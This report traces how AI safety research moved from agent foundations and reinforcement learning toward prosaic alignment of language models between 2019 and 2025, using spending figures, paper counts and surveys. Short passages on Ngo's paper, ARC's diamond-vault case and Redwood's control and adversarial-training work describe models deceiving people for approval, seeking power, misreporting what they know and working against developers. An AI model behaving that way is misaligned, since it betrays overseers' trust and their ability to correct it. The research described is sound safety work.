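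DeepMind's safety researchers mostly studied reinforcement learning agents. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues worked on finding rare but catastrophic failures. Random testing takes many trials to find a failure in a good agent, so they first tried situations in which earlier, weaker versions had failed. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues tried to stop agents from causing damage on the way to a goal by penalising them for closing off tasks that someone might want done later. Some of DeepMind's work was more theoretical. Tom Everitt, for example, used causal diagrams to separate what an agent has reason to observe from what it has reason to control. But the agents in those diagrams learned from rewards, as existing systems did.

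CHAI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016, concentrated on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system isn't given a reward but works out what a person wants by watching how they behave. Rohin Shah, in *What’s been happening in AI alignment*, described his research at CHAI as deep reinforcement learning in environments that involve humans. Agents can become very good at competitive games by playing against copies of themselves, but a copy is a poor substitute for a human teammate. In one such experiment in 2019, Carroll and colleagues found that an agent trained on how people play cooperated with them better than one that had practised only with itself.

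FHI covered a much wider range of topics, from AI governance to engineered pathogens, and most of its AI work was on strategy, forecasting and policy. Its technical researchers tended towards theory. For example, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proved that an agent guaranteed to eventually find the best strategy must try every option, so it will sooner or later fall into any trap in its environment.

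| Group | Spending in 2019 | Main technical work, 2019–20 | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $6.0 million | Agent foundations; alternatives to gradient descent | None among its main public projects |
| CHAI | $2.0 million | Learning what people want from their behaviour | Little |
| FHI | Not disclosed | Theory of learning agents; some work on debate and amplification | Little |
| OpenAI safety team | Not disclosed | Human preferences; debate | Yes |
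| DeepMind safety team | Not disclosed | Reinforcement learning agents | Little |

### Counting the work

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, by Riedel and Deibel, is the most systematic attempt to list the field's research. It lists about 360 papers, books and reports that safety-focused organisations produced from 2016 to 2020. These organisations produced 73 technical papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020, and the largest contributors were CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. MIRI was not among the largest contributors, and its only papers in the 2020 data were ones it had first released years before.

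The database can't settle the question by itself, because it has only two classes. "Technical" covers anything about the design of AI systems, including both theorems about ideal agents and experiments on neural networks. "Meta" covers forecasting, governance and strategy. Riedel and Deibel also left blog posts out of their main analysis because they had collected them too haphazardly. With blog posts included, the 2020 fall in technical papers becomes a rise, from 125 items to 161. Riedel and Deibel had no good explanation for the fall and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of the data.

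Larks's annual reviews use finer labels, tagging each piece of work by subject. For the year to November 2020, they describe 46 pieces by the five groups. By their tags, 19 are technical, including four on agent foundations (two from MIRI, one from CHAI and one from FHI). For 2019 there are 14 technical pieces, with one tagged as agent foundations and three more under "AI theory". On this count, agent foundations and similar theory made up between a fifth and a third of the field's published technical work.

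These are small numbers, and the tags are one reader's judgement. The only 2019 piece tagged as agent foundations is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which is about trained networks. Cohen and Hutter's trap theorem is tagged as reinforcement learning, although it is about an ideal agent. Retagging a few pieces would move the share by about ten percentage points in either direction. The reviews also leave some things out. None of the four OpenAI pieces they describe for 2019 has a technical tag, although the company's researchers were training GPT-2 on human preferences that year.

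Shah wrote that his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a third survey, barely touched on interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained network), adversarial examples and several other areas, which are mostly machine learning topics. Riedel and Deibel excluded more machine learning research by leaving out papers that people would probably have written without any concern about advanced AI. These omissions make agent foundations look more prominent than it was. MIRI's secrecy makes it look less prominent, and is probably the larger distortion because most of the work of some 20 people is missing.

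Measured by spending, however, MIRI accounted for roughly two thirds of the combined total for MIRI, CHAI and Ought in 2019. It spent about three times as much as CHAI. Ought, a San Francisco non-profit that tested Christiano's idea of breaking hard questions into easy ones, spent about $1.2 million. MIRI's share overstates its place in the whole field because it leaves out the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, whose costs nobody outside those labs knew.

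In the last section's worked example, a field whose researchers give prosaic AI an even chance should have half its people on prosaic work. The real field was already past half when measured by published output, so moving more people to prosaic work would have made the balance worse. It was well short of half when measured by disclosed spending, in which case Jones had a point. The true share was probably somewhere in between, which left much less room for improvement than in the example, where only 19 people in 100 did prosaic work.

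MIRI's public work in 2020 appeared largely as forum posts, while CHAI and the companies wrote more for machine learning conferences. Someone who learned about the field from forums like LessWrong, as Jones seems to have done, would have seen a disproportionate amount of agent foundations work and could easily have overestimated the field's focus on it.

### Machine learning but not language models

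The premise is closer to the truth if it means that the field paid little attention to language models. Of the 19 technical pieces from 2020, only the summarisation paper involved training one. Another, by Christiano, used a thought experiment about a model that translates between two languages when no translated text exists and nobody can check the result. Nearly all the rest dealt with reinforcement learning, inferring people's goals from their behaviour, or theory. In 2019, Ought, which was not one of the five groups, had broken a larger question into smaller ones and used GPT-2 to answer them. These were exceptions in a field that had mostly prepared for agents that learn by acting in an environment.

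That had been reasonable in 2016, but by the summer of 2020 it looked less so. Some of the research would clearly carry over. Learning from human preferences moved to language models with little change, because people can compare two paragraphs as easily as two movements of a simulated robot. It was less obvious what a penalty for side effects should mean for a system that only writes text.

Most researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and CHAI, then, were already working on prosaic alignment and didn't need to be persuaded to take it up. Studying large language models would have been a change for them, but a smaller one than Jones had in mind. They would have needed a different system to experiment on and some new tools. Mainly researchers who worked on pure theory would have needed extensive retraining.

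### When did they expect general AI?

Views on timelines in the field were also mixed. Soares wrote in 2018 that many people at MIRI considered short timelines at least plausible and some were alarmed by the speed of machine learning, but that there was a lot of disagreement. He took this into account in MIRI's secrecy policy. He reasoned that if deep learning was already very close to general AI, MIRI's ideas had little time to influence how people built it, and secrecy would matter less. Most of the value of MIRI's work would then come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. He wouldn't commit MIRI to a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

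Short timelines were common enough by 2019 to draw criticism. Jessica Taylor, a co-founder of the small research organisation Median Group, argued that people in the field had reasons to exaggerate how close general AI was. She said that funders reward big claims, and that people who believe in short timelines often also believe in secrecy, which makes their arguments hard to check. Her essay doesn't show how many people held such views, but she would have had little to criticise if the field had expected general AI to be far off.

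Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy made the most detailed forecast, in a draft report released in September 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with roughly the algorithms of the time, using several comparisons, such as the total computation that evolution performed in producing humans. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation, assuming that hardware and algorithms would each double in efficiency every two to three years. If both doubled every two and a half years, a dollar would buy about 17 million times as much effective training after three decades.

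Cotra's central estimate gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050. She did most of the work between the release of GPT-2 and the weeks after GPT-3, so the report doesn't cleanly measure opinion before or after GPT-3. It is also one person's forecast, though she made it at one of the field's largest funders. Her median of about thirty years is long by most standards, and a decade longer than the median in the survey Ord relied on in 2014.

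But the forecast's main calculation assumed prosaic AI, meaning that somebody would train a very large model with methods similar to existing ones. A person could therefore expect general AI to be decades away and still expect it to be prosaic. Anyone who accepted Cotra's method had already accepted much of what the writers on scaling were trying to show.

Even with a median forecast of 2050, researchers had reason to plan mainly for earlier dates. Christiano guessed that work is worth ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years, and Cotra put the chance of that at 15%. Multiplying probability by value gives early arrival a weight of 1.5 (0.15 × 10) and later arrival a weight of 0.85 (0.85 × 1). If both estimates were right, nearly two thirds of the expected value of alignment work done in 2020 came from futures in which transformative AI arrived by the mid-2030s, when it was most likely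 to be prosaic.

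## Did the people who wrote about scaling mean to redirect safety research?

Judging by what they said, most people who wrote about scaling didn't mean to redirect safety research. Of those who argued in 2020 and 2021 that larger language models might lead to general AI, only orthonormal clearly asked readers to support different safety research. Gwern wanted to correct AI experts, and Jones wanted to warn that much larger models were probably coming. People don't always state their motives, but anyone who hoped to move researchers or money had good reason to ask openly.

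### Gwern

Gwern explained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he was writing at such length because OpenAI had released the GPT-3 paper without a blog post or other publicity, and the paper seemed to have sunk "almost without a trace". The little public discussion he saw was dismissive.

He mainly criticized AI researchers. He wrote that they had no coherent account of how AI progresses or which achievements should alarm anyone, and that they didn't learn from their failed predictions. In his view, they mostly wanted to calm the public and stay respectable. He called their comments on AI risk "meaningless" because they would say the same things in public whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true.

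That point concerns safety, but it has little to do with redirecting safety research. A reader who accepted it would no longer be reassured by experts who said general AI was far away, and might even join the safety field. But people already at MIRI or on OpenAI's safety team had never relied on that reassurance, so the point gave them no reason to prefer one kind of safety work to another.

Gwern did suggest a research project to develop a better test of models' flexible abilities, because GPT-3's most surprising writing hardly showed up in its scores on standard language benchmarks. He also urged readers to look at samples of the model's output and not rely on the graphs.

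Branwen gave a fuller account of his motives four years later, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024). He said he first came across the argument for scaling in the mid-2000s, in the work of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who held that AI would get nowhere until computers matched the brain's power, and that the right methods would then turn up. He found this ludicrous because he thought good algorithms required deep insight. But he kept following the forecasts of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and slowly changed his mind as researchers trained larger networks on more data and found more uses for them.

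GPT-3 was the "crucial test" for him, because the paper should have been unimpressive if scaling didn't work. He then found people on Twitter saying the results showed how badly scaling worked, since the model hadn't even set records. "That made me so angry I had to write all this up," he told Patel. People often simplify their motives in hindsight, but this recollection matches what he wrote in 2020.

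Gwern came closest to a safety motive in a comment from July 2020, which Jones copied into the discussion of his own post. In it, Gwern asked why nearly everyone had been wrong about scaling, and how to avoid "spending the next decade being surprised in potentially very bad ways". He had followed discussions of AI risk for years and knew what might be at stake, but the remedy he sought was a better way to forecast AI. He left it to readers to decide whether to change their research as a result.

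### Orthonormal

Orthonormal went further in *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, posted in July 2020. After comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2, Orthonormal concluded that a later GPT model might be transformative without any new breakthrough, and asked for more support for safety projects that would help if general AI turned out to resemble GPT.

Even this doesn't quite fit the definition of redirection, because orthonormal still backed MIRI. The post called for more prosaic work, but not for anyone to give up agent foundations. The difference matters little to a donor with a fixed budget, who can only give more to one group by giving less to another. It matters more for the field as a whole, because in the earlier worked example a newcomer who takes up prosaic work adds about a third more value than someone who leaves other safety work to do it.

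### Jones

Jones wrote his post partly in reply to orthonormal, who thought the situation had one consolation, a lower chance of a hardware overhang. An overhang is a period when people could already build transformative AI but haven't realised it. When somebody finally builds it, it is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones feared that an overhang had already begun.

Most of *Are we in an AI overhang?* consists of rough estimates of what might stop companies from building much larger models. He found few obstacles:

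- **Cost:** the usual estimate for GPT-3 implied about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day of computing, while the cheapest suitable hardware might bring that down to $25.
- **Text:** a model trained with a thousand times the compute would want about 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books would supply more than that.
- **Chips:** GPT-3 had needed about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, so several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could use up the supply.

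Jones made no request in the post, and ended it by hoping that progress would slow down if a model a thousand times larger still wasn't an obvious rival to humans.

In a comment listed on the page *All of Andy Jones's Comments + Replies*, Jones complained that much safety work suited only a hypothetical AI, but he immediately added that he couldn't criticise too loudly when his own anxiety about AI was less than two months old. He also suspected himself of something like the "peso problem", an economics term for dismissing a forecast of disaster because the disaster hasn't happened yet. The name comes from investors who expected the Mexican peso to fall for years before it did in 1976. Much safety work had prepared for a self-improving AI that would emerge suddenly from something harmless. If AI instead arrived through large language models that everyone could see coming, that work would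 look misplaced, but it could still have been a reasonable precaution.

Jones was also unsure whether people should move. In the same discussion, he brought up the drunkard who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. He said, "entirely seriously", that he could never decide whether the story showed that it was wise to look in the light or to hunt around in the dark. Another commenter thought people should spend some time searching and a lot of time making better streetlights.

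Jones did change his own career, and he later answered questions on LessWrong about job interviews and remote work at Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff had founded. But in his 2020 comments he seems to have been working out what he thought, and he never told anyone else to follow him.

Another newcomer made the same complaint in *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT?*, a question posted on LessWrong after GPT-3 came out. The questioner, who didn't follow the subject closely, noted a "striking disconnect" between recent AI and the concepts people used to discuss alignment and agent foundations. The questioner suggested that some safety researchers might be like ancient Greek philosophers who reasoned carefully about the gods but never imagined one as alien as Azathoth, a mindless deity from horror fiction. Like Jones, the questioner knew the field mostly from LessWrong,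 where theory was overrepresented.

### EleutherAI and Kokotajlo

EleutherAI was a volunteer group that formed in 2020 to build and publish language models like GPT-3. In 2021 it defended this partly on safety grounds. OpenAI let approved users send text to GPT-3 and read the replies, but not examine or change the network. Researchers outside a few companies therefore couldn't do some kinds of safety work on large models, and EleutherAI wanted to make that work possible.

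This is closer to redirection than anything Gwern or Jones wrote. It removed one of the obstacles for researchers who already thought prosaic work mattered more, though it didn't try to persuade others of that. It also carried a risk that essays don't, because anyone can download a published model, including people with no interest in safety, and nobody can take it back.

Daniel Kokotajlo's posts from the same period were mainly about timelines, and in them he argued that transformative AI could arrive sooner than many forecasts suggested. That view supports prosaic work indirectly, since AI that arrives early is more likely to use current methods. But short timelines are also a reason to work on policy or on security at AI companies, so a reader could agree with Kokotajlo about timelines without knowing which research to do.

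### What a sceptic took the argument to be

The most detailed sceptical reply came from a blogger better known as nostalgebraist, nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*. The post is an unfinished draft, written in July 2021 and published that November. It sets out the case that Gwern and others had made in four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering a language model's loss with more compute and data.
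2. The loss might keep falling until only the true unpredictability of text remains.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in human text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models smarter by enough to matter.

None of these steps is about safety research. An opponent who had read the enthusiasts closely found a claim about what AI would do, but no request.

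nost accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. Scaling might lead to general AI eventually, but the first three steps can't show whether a noticeably smarter model needs ten times the compute or 10^100 times. The enthusiasts' evidence on this point was that GPT-3 seemed so much smarter than GPT-2. The blogger thought they were measuring it badly. A language model tries to continue a text, and it has no reason to show what it knows. To find out whether a mouse can solve a maze, researchers put food at the end. The equivalent for a language model is to train it a little on the task, so that it has a reason to use whatever ability it has.

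Other researchers had done this with BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller, which then did about as well on most tasks as GPT-3 did from examples in a prompt. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its published scores suggested, or the extra size had added very little. The blogger also cited experiments by another writer, janus, which suggested that examples help mainly by clarifying what the user wants. When the instruction was clear enough, adding more examples didn't help, and a single example sometimes made the results worse.

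The draft predicted that larger language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". A reader who agreed would have had less reason to take up safety research on them. But nost and Gwern largely agreed that the next step for research was to find a better way to learn what these models could do.

### Did the writers think about the harm?

Anyone who wrote openly to redirect safety research needed some view of how much the writing would also help AI companies. Gwern's view was a forecast in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that few organisations were likely to change their approach because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

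Two years later, someone asked Gwern under Jones's post whether he had changed his opinion of OpenAI's rivals. He answered that DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had both "moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020", and that he hadn't really expected otherwise. That is hard to reconcile with his 2020 description of them as too set in their views to change until it was too late. He attributed the change to how well scaling had worked, so the episode doesn't show that essays had persuaded anyone. But his main reason in 2020 for thinking open discussion was safe was that the rivals wouldn't listen, and they did change course.

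One reader called Gwern's comment a persuasive essay for competing with OpenAI, and could have said much the same of Jones's post. Jones wrote it as a warning, but much of it could have gone into a pitch to investors. He said a billion-dollar project required only that executives stop treating language models as speculative research and start counting "quarters-till-profitability". In the comments he called it "pants-on-head loony" for a company to pass up a 70% chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology when it would cost a billion. To show that larger models were coming, he had to show that they would be profitable, and an executive could use that argument as easily as a safety researcher.

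The LessWrong moderator who promoted the post weighed the harm and talked to some other people first. He liked the post's quick estimates and thought the question mattered for a lot of thinking about AI risk. He also singled out Gwern's comment, which another reader had wanted fewer people to see, because it had helped him understand what the different AI companies were doing.

The moderator was generous in saying that the post gave unusual weight to safety. Jones said he was worried, but the post doesn't discuss how to make AI safe, and the exchange about safety research took place in the comments. The moderator had a stronger point when he said that the post had already spread. Slashdot, a technology news site, had run the opening of *Are we in an AI overhang?* under its own headline. But this only shows that promoting the post did little extra harm, not that Jones was right to publish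 it, which the moderator didn't have to decide.

### The October 2021 thread

LessWrong users argued about that question more directly in October 2021, in the comments on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a memoir by someone who was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a related organisation that ran workshops.) The author recalled being discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that a real conversation about timelines in the LessWrong community would make AI come sooner.

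A commenter asked whether anyone believed that talking about short timelines had sped up AI progress. One person replied that they more or less did, though they didn't think the effect was huge. They thought such talk had some influence on scaling laws research, which then had some influence on OpenAI's decision to scale its models aggressively, and that this sped up progress by "a decent amount". Over the years, they had also come to think that more of the important people in AI read LessWrong than they had assumed. They still guessed that open discussion had done more good than harm, but they had thought about it for a long time and wouldn't call someone crazy for concluding the opposite.

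The chain of causes is plausible, but the commenter offered only an impression of each link. To test it, someone would have to ask the scaling researchers what led them to that work, and nobody in the thread did.

Another participant thought the worry might have made sense in 2017 but was now out of date. A company leader who still wasn't betting on scaling after GPT-3 and everything Gwern and OpenAI had said about it wouldn't be persuaded by one more LessWrong post. The first commenter disagreed, saying that most AI companies still weren't taking the scaling hypothesis seriously, so there were plenty left to persuade.

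The participant who thought the worry was out of date also distinguished between two claims a writer might make. In their view, saying that timelines are short is harmless, except perhaps when a famous person says it in a major newspaper. Saying that timelines are short because a certain method will lead to general AI can be harmful if the method is obscure, or if it is well known but not widely accepted and the writer adds new evidence or a good new argument for it. They gave the scaling hypothesis as an example of the latter case.

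By this test, the essays of 2020 were risky, because Gwern and Jones both explained the method and added arguments that many readers hadn't seen. But a writer who wanted to redirect safety research could hardly have avoided this risk. To choose what to work on, researchers need to know what kind of AI to expect as well as when it may arrive. A writer can leave out engineering details and cost estimates, but still has to make the central claim, such as that general AI may arrive by 2035 as a very large language model, and companies can use that claim to decide what to build.

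Two more people replied. One recalled thinking in about 2014 that existing image methods would probably work on music if somebody first turned the songs into pictures of their frequencies. The first paper they knew of that did something similar came out in 2018. If they had posted the idea, somebody might have done this up to four years sooner, or nobody might have acted on it. The other pointed out that a post can only give away the path to general AI if its writer has identified that path quite precisely. If timelines are short enough for that to be possible, other people will probably find the path soon anyway.

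### Later arguments for and against publishing

By 2023 the debate had moved from essays about scaling to test results for particular models. Christiano wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe. He was encouraging the team to publish more and knew that many readers would disagree.

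He wasn't trying to change what safety researchers worked on. He most wanted to inform AI developers and governments. A company that underestimates its model will take too few precautions, for example against theft, because the security it needs depends on how much harm a stolen copy could do. He thought governments responded largely to what AI can do. He believed a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk "by tens of percent".

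Christiano also thought that small groups shouldn't act alone against the consensus about a risk. He believed that most safety researchers favoured sharing this kind of information, and said he would become more doubtful if he learned that a majority opposed it. There is little sign that the people who wrote about scaling in 2020 consulted anyone on this point. The nearest thing was the LessWrong moderator's conversations, which he had after Jones published.

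He also remarked in passing that the world would be safer if people had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million, on a larger number of worse computers. Companies would then have found it very hard to spend much more, so later progress would have been slower and easier to regulate. If he was right, a 2020 essay that persuaded a company to scale up early may have done less harm than its critics feared. Still, he said he would strongly discourage people from deliberately speeding up AI to improve safety, even for language-model agents, which he considered an unusually safe kind of AI.

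Tamsin Leake took nearly the opposite position in a 2024 LessWrong post. She argued that alignment researchers need to succeed before somebody builds an unaligned superintelligence. In her view, far more people, with far more money, are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, so almost any published idea about AI will help the builders more. She advised alignment researchers to share ideas privately or keep them to themselves.

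Leake answered some of the defences of Jones's post. She replied to the defence that an idea is already public by saying that publicity is a matter of degree, so if a ship has 85% sailed, people shouldn't push it to 87%. She also argued that labelling an idea as frightening doesn't help, because readers still learn which ideas are powerful.

But besides essays about scaling, she also objected to people publishing prosaic research, including work on what happens inside neural networks. In the comments she said that research on what goals to give an AI tended to be safer to publish. Her examples included decision theory and embedded agency, both part of agent foundations. So a field that followed her advice would have an extra reason to prefer theory, at least for work people want to discuss in public.

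Her critics thought she had misjudged the numbers. One pointed out that more than ten times as many people were working directly on more capable AI as on safety. If every safety researcher moved to that work and was as able as the people already doing it, AI progress would speed up by less than 10%. If they stopped publishing and became half as productive as a result, safety research would lose half its output. The calculation is reasonable for the average result, but a single result can matter much more. Another participant gave the example of learning from human preferences, a method that safety researchers had developed and that let OpenAI turn its text predictors into a very useful product.

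Leo Gao, a co-founder of EleutherAI, made a different objection. He said that it is hard to think of an idea that would help AI companies much, and even harder to convince them of it, because they hear too many ideas, don't know which are correct, and ignore those without strong experimental evidence. The evidence for scaling had come from OpenAI's published experiments, and an essayist could only explain what it meant.

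Leake then said she mainly wanted people to think harder before publishing, since some published by default. This was a more modest request than the one in her post, and Christiano could have agreed with it.

The writers of 2020 and 2021 had said much less about what publishing might do. Their aims were mostly narrower too:

| Writer | Main aim | Main readers | Change sought in safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
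| Gwern | Correct experts who dismissed scaling | People who trusted those experts | None stated as an aim; suggested better tests of language models |
| Orthonormal | Prepare for general AI that resembles GPT | LessWrong readers | More support for prosaic projects, while still backing MIRI |
| Jones | Warn that much larger models were coming | LessWrong readers | None in the post; a complaint in the comments |
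| EleutherAI | Give outsiders large models to study | Researchers without access to one | More work on large models |
| Kokotajlo | Argue for shorter timelines | People who forecast AI | Implied at most |
| nost | Dispute how quickly scaling makes models smarter | Scaling enthusiasts | None stated as an aim; wanted better tests of language models |

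## Did researchers move to prosaic alignment?

By 2025 safety research was overwhelmingly prosaic, but most of the people doing it were new to the field, and few had come from other kinds of safety work. Agent foundations and similar theory fell from roughly a quarter of published technical work in 2019 and 2020 to less than a tenth, mainly because everything else grew much faster.

### The first nine months

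By spring 2021, Andy Jones still knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of GPT-3. He had assumed his reaction was about average, but now thought he had been an outlier.

This is early evidence against any large movement, but Jones had set a demanding test. A member of OpenAI's safety team could respond to GPT-3 by choosing a different next experiment, without dropping anything. People may also have changed their minds long before they changed jobs. About ten months later, another commenter on the same post reported that many engineers training large models expected general AI within five to ten years. The commenter wanted people with very short timelines to write more about them, because the view seemed common but few people discussed it.

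New safety groups were also forming when Jones was writing. Paul Christiano announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that April, and Anthropic announced its launch in May.

### The groups founded in 2021

The former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. They had little need to learn about scaling from an essay. They planned to build large models and study how to make them reliable, steerable and interpretable. In one of the company's first papers, published in December 2021, researchers analyzed very small language models, with at most two layers, to work out what calculations they had learned.

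In another paper that month, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed studying alignment by trying to make a general text assistant helpful, honest and harmless. Their simplest method was to put 14 invented conversations between a person and a well-behaved assistant before the user's text, so that the model would continue in the same manner. Larger models benefited more from this, and the largest lost hardly any of their ability at other tasks.

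Askell and colleagues then compared training methods on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Imitation learning trains a model to copy good answers, while ranked preference modelling trains it to score better answers above worse ones. Ranking did much better than imitation when answers differed by degree, and its advantage often grew with model size. When answers were simply right or wrong, training a model to tell them apart did about as well as imitation. Models also needed fewer human comparisons if they were first trained on public rankings, such as Reddit votes. Studying how the methods' performance changed with scale required a range of language models, including large ones, which few safety groups had in 2021.

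ARC's first research was prosaic too, but it involved no experiments. In a report on "eliciting latent knowledge", also from December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might replace the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. The AI's network may contain the information that the diamond is gone, but if people train it by rewarding answers that look right to them, it may learn to report what the camera shows. The three researchers wanted a training method that would make the AI report the information in its network. They repeatedly proposed a method, looked for a conceivable case in which it failed, and started again. The work is mathematical and conceptual, but it's about networks trained with present methods, so a theorist could take it up without running experiments.

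Redwood Research began with a narrower problem: it tried to make a language model continue stories without describing anyone getting hurt, with an extremely low failure rate. Its researchers trained a second model to recognise violent continuations, paid people to find examples that it missed, and trained it again on those. People using a software tool then took 26 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 13, so the method helped but didn't come close to removing every failure.

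Redwood later took up "control", which assumes that a model may be working against its developers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) describes a method in which researchers secretly replace the model in a planned deployment with one they have deliberately made misaligned. They then run a simulation until there is a catastrophe, the safeguards catch the replacement, or the scenario ends safely. The review estimated that nine people at Redwood were doing this.

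These groups gave prosaic researchers new places to work, but they are weak evidence that researchers changed direction. Christiano had argued for prosaic alignment since 2016, and Anthropic's founders already worked on neural networks. Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's founders, is a better example of a researcher who moved, because he previously worked at MIRI.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, instead restated the old problem for new systems. In the *Fantasia* example that MIRI used, somebody writes down a goal for the broom, with bad results. Ngo's 2022 paper on alignment from a deep learning perspective describes a network with no written goal, which developers train on large amounts of data and then reward when people approve of its behaviour. The network may learn to seek approval by deceiving people. It may also form goals that produce approved behaviour in training but different behaviour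 in new situations, and many such goals would give it a reason to seek power. MIRI had worried about similar outcomes for years, but a machine learning researcher could now connect each step to a training method they already used.

### What the first survey could show

In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues tried to map the field without deciding on its topics in advance. They collected 707 research papers and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers. A language model turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar lists, and a clustering program sorted these into five groups. The researchers then read what was in each group and named it:

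- **agent alignment**, mostly about systems that learn by reinforcement;
- **alignment foundations**, which is close to agent foundations;
- **tool alignment**, about systems such as language models that turn an input into an output;
- **value alignment**, about finding out what people want;
- **AI governance**.

Kirchner and colleagues found that the field was growing quickly, "with several subfields emerging in parallel". This is some evidence that prosaic work was not displacing theory by 2022, since one subfield could grow without another shrinking. But it doesn't show how far the balance had shifted. They gave each group's share by year only in a graph, without the numbers, and the group sizes they reported add up to 3,201 texts, about 350 more than they said they had sorted. The survey also included three times as many forum posts as papers, which gave a lot of weight to the places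 where theorists published.

### What the yearly reviews list

Annual reviews, which began in 2023, cover the later years better. The latest, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), by the research consultancy Arb Research, covers the year to 30 November 2025. It sorts about 800 links by "research agenda", meaning a set of people with similar methods and aims. The 2024 review had about 300 links and the 2023 review had about 200. Arb Research attributed the increase partly to a more thorough search, and estimated that the field was growing by around 20% a year.

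The reviews use "prosaic alignment" much more narrowly than this report has so far. In 2023 they applied it only to training that nudges a model's outputs in the right direction, such as learning from human preferences. The 2024 edition renamed this "iterative alignment", to give it a name researchers could accept for their own work. In this report's broader sense, most of what the reviews list is prosaic, including interpretability, control and tests for dangerous abilities.

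The counts below show roughly how many outputs the 2025 edition lists on each topic. A paper can be counted more than once, and the counts exclude the reviewers' separate lists for each company.

| Type of work | Outputs listed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a model's behaviour from outside | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Tests of models' abilities and behaviour | 183 | 24% |
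| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of several AIs, and whose values to follow | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to help with alignment | 25 | 3% |
| AI designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

The counts are approximate. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and said they had missed a lot of work. A reader connected with one of the listed organisations also complained that its entry cited three made-up titles and a nonexistent critique with a placeholder link. A few such errors wouldn't change the general picture, because the true amount of theory work would have to be several times the count to match interpretability.

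Prosaic alignment itself also changed, which the table doesn't show. Only two entries in the 2025 review directly continue the field's main experimental work of 2020, on reinforcement learning safety and on assistants that learn people's preferences. Together they have 16 outputs, about 2% of the total. Most of the rest was now about language models.

That change addresses much of Jones's complaint that safety researchers were preparing for a hypothetical kind of AI. The people who made it were already prosaic researchers, so it isn't redirection in the strict sense. Rohin Shah, for example, had worked on reinforcement learning at CHAI. By 2025 he was at Google DeepMind, and Arb Research listed him among those working on ways to monitor the written reasoning of language models.

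### How many people were there?

A count of people gives a similar picture. One estimate put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from a list of organisations, each with a main topic and an estimated staff. Without a group that appears twice and three that had closed, the entries add up to 614 people:

| Main topic of the organisation | Full-time staff, 2025 | Share |
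|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly experimental | 200 | 33% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 100 | 16% |
| Language model safety | 82 | 13% |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 29 | 5% |
| Security | 21 | 3% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Other | 52 | 8% |

The list gives each organisation only one topic, so all 40 people listed for Anthropic appear under interpretability, though many worked on other things. The staff numbers are estimates from organisations' websites. Someone at CHAI said that its entry of 10 should be closer to 18, and that the list missed many Chinese groups and university researchers who don't call their work AI safety.

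The number of prosaic researchers could be much larger. The reviews give rough guesses of about 1,000 people doing iterative alignment in 2023, at least that many in 2024, and more than 500 in 2025. The lower figure for 2025 probably reflects a different guess rather than people leaving. Most of these people worked on the teams that turn a trained network into a usable product. They used methods that safety researchers had developed, but someone whose job is to make a chatbot more helpful hasn't necessarily joined the safety field, let alone switched to prosaic alignment from other safety work.

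The fastest growth after 2022 was outside technical research. By the same estimates, the number of people in AI governance, policy and advocacy grew from about 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, while technical research doubled. The real increase may be smaller. A researcher at one large centre in the 2025 list said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on the risks of advanced AI. But some of the movement was deliberate. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reports that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had made governance research its top recommendation, after four years of ranking technical safety first.

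### When did machine learning conferences change?

Headcounts leave out most university researchers, but counts of conference papers include their work. A 2026 project used a language model to check the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. The model classed 2,328 of them as safety papers.

| Conference year | Papers on safety | Safety as a share of the total | Total papers accepted |
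|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
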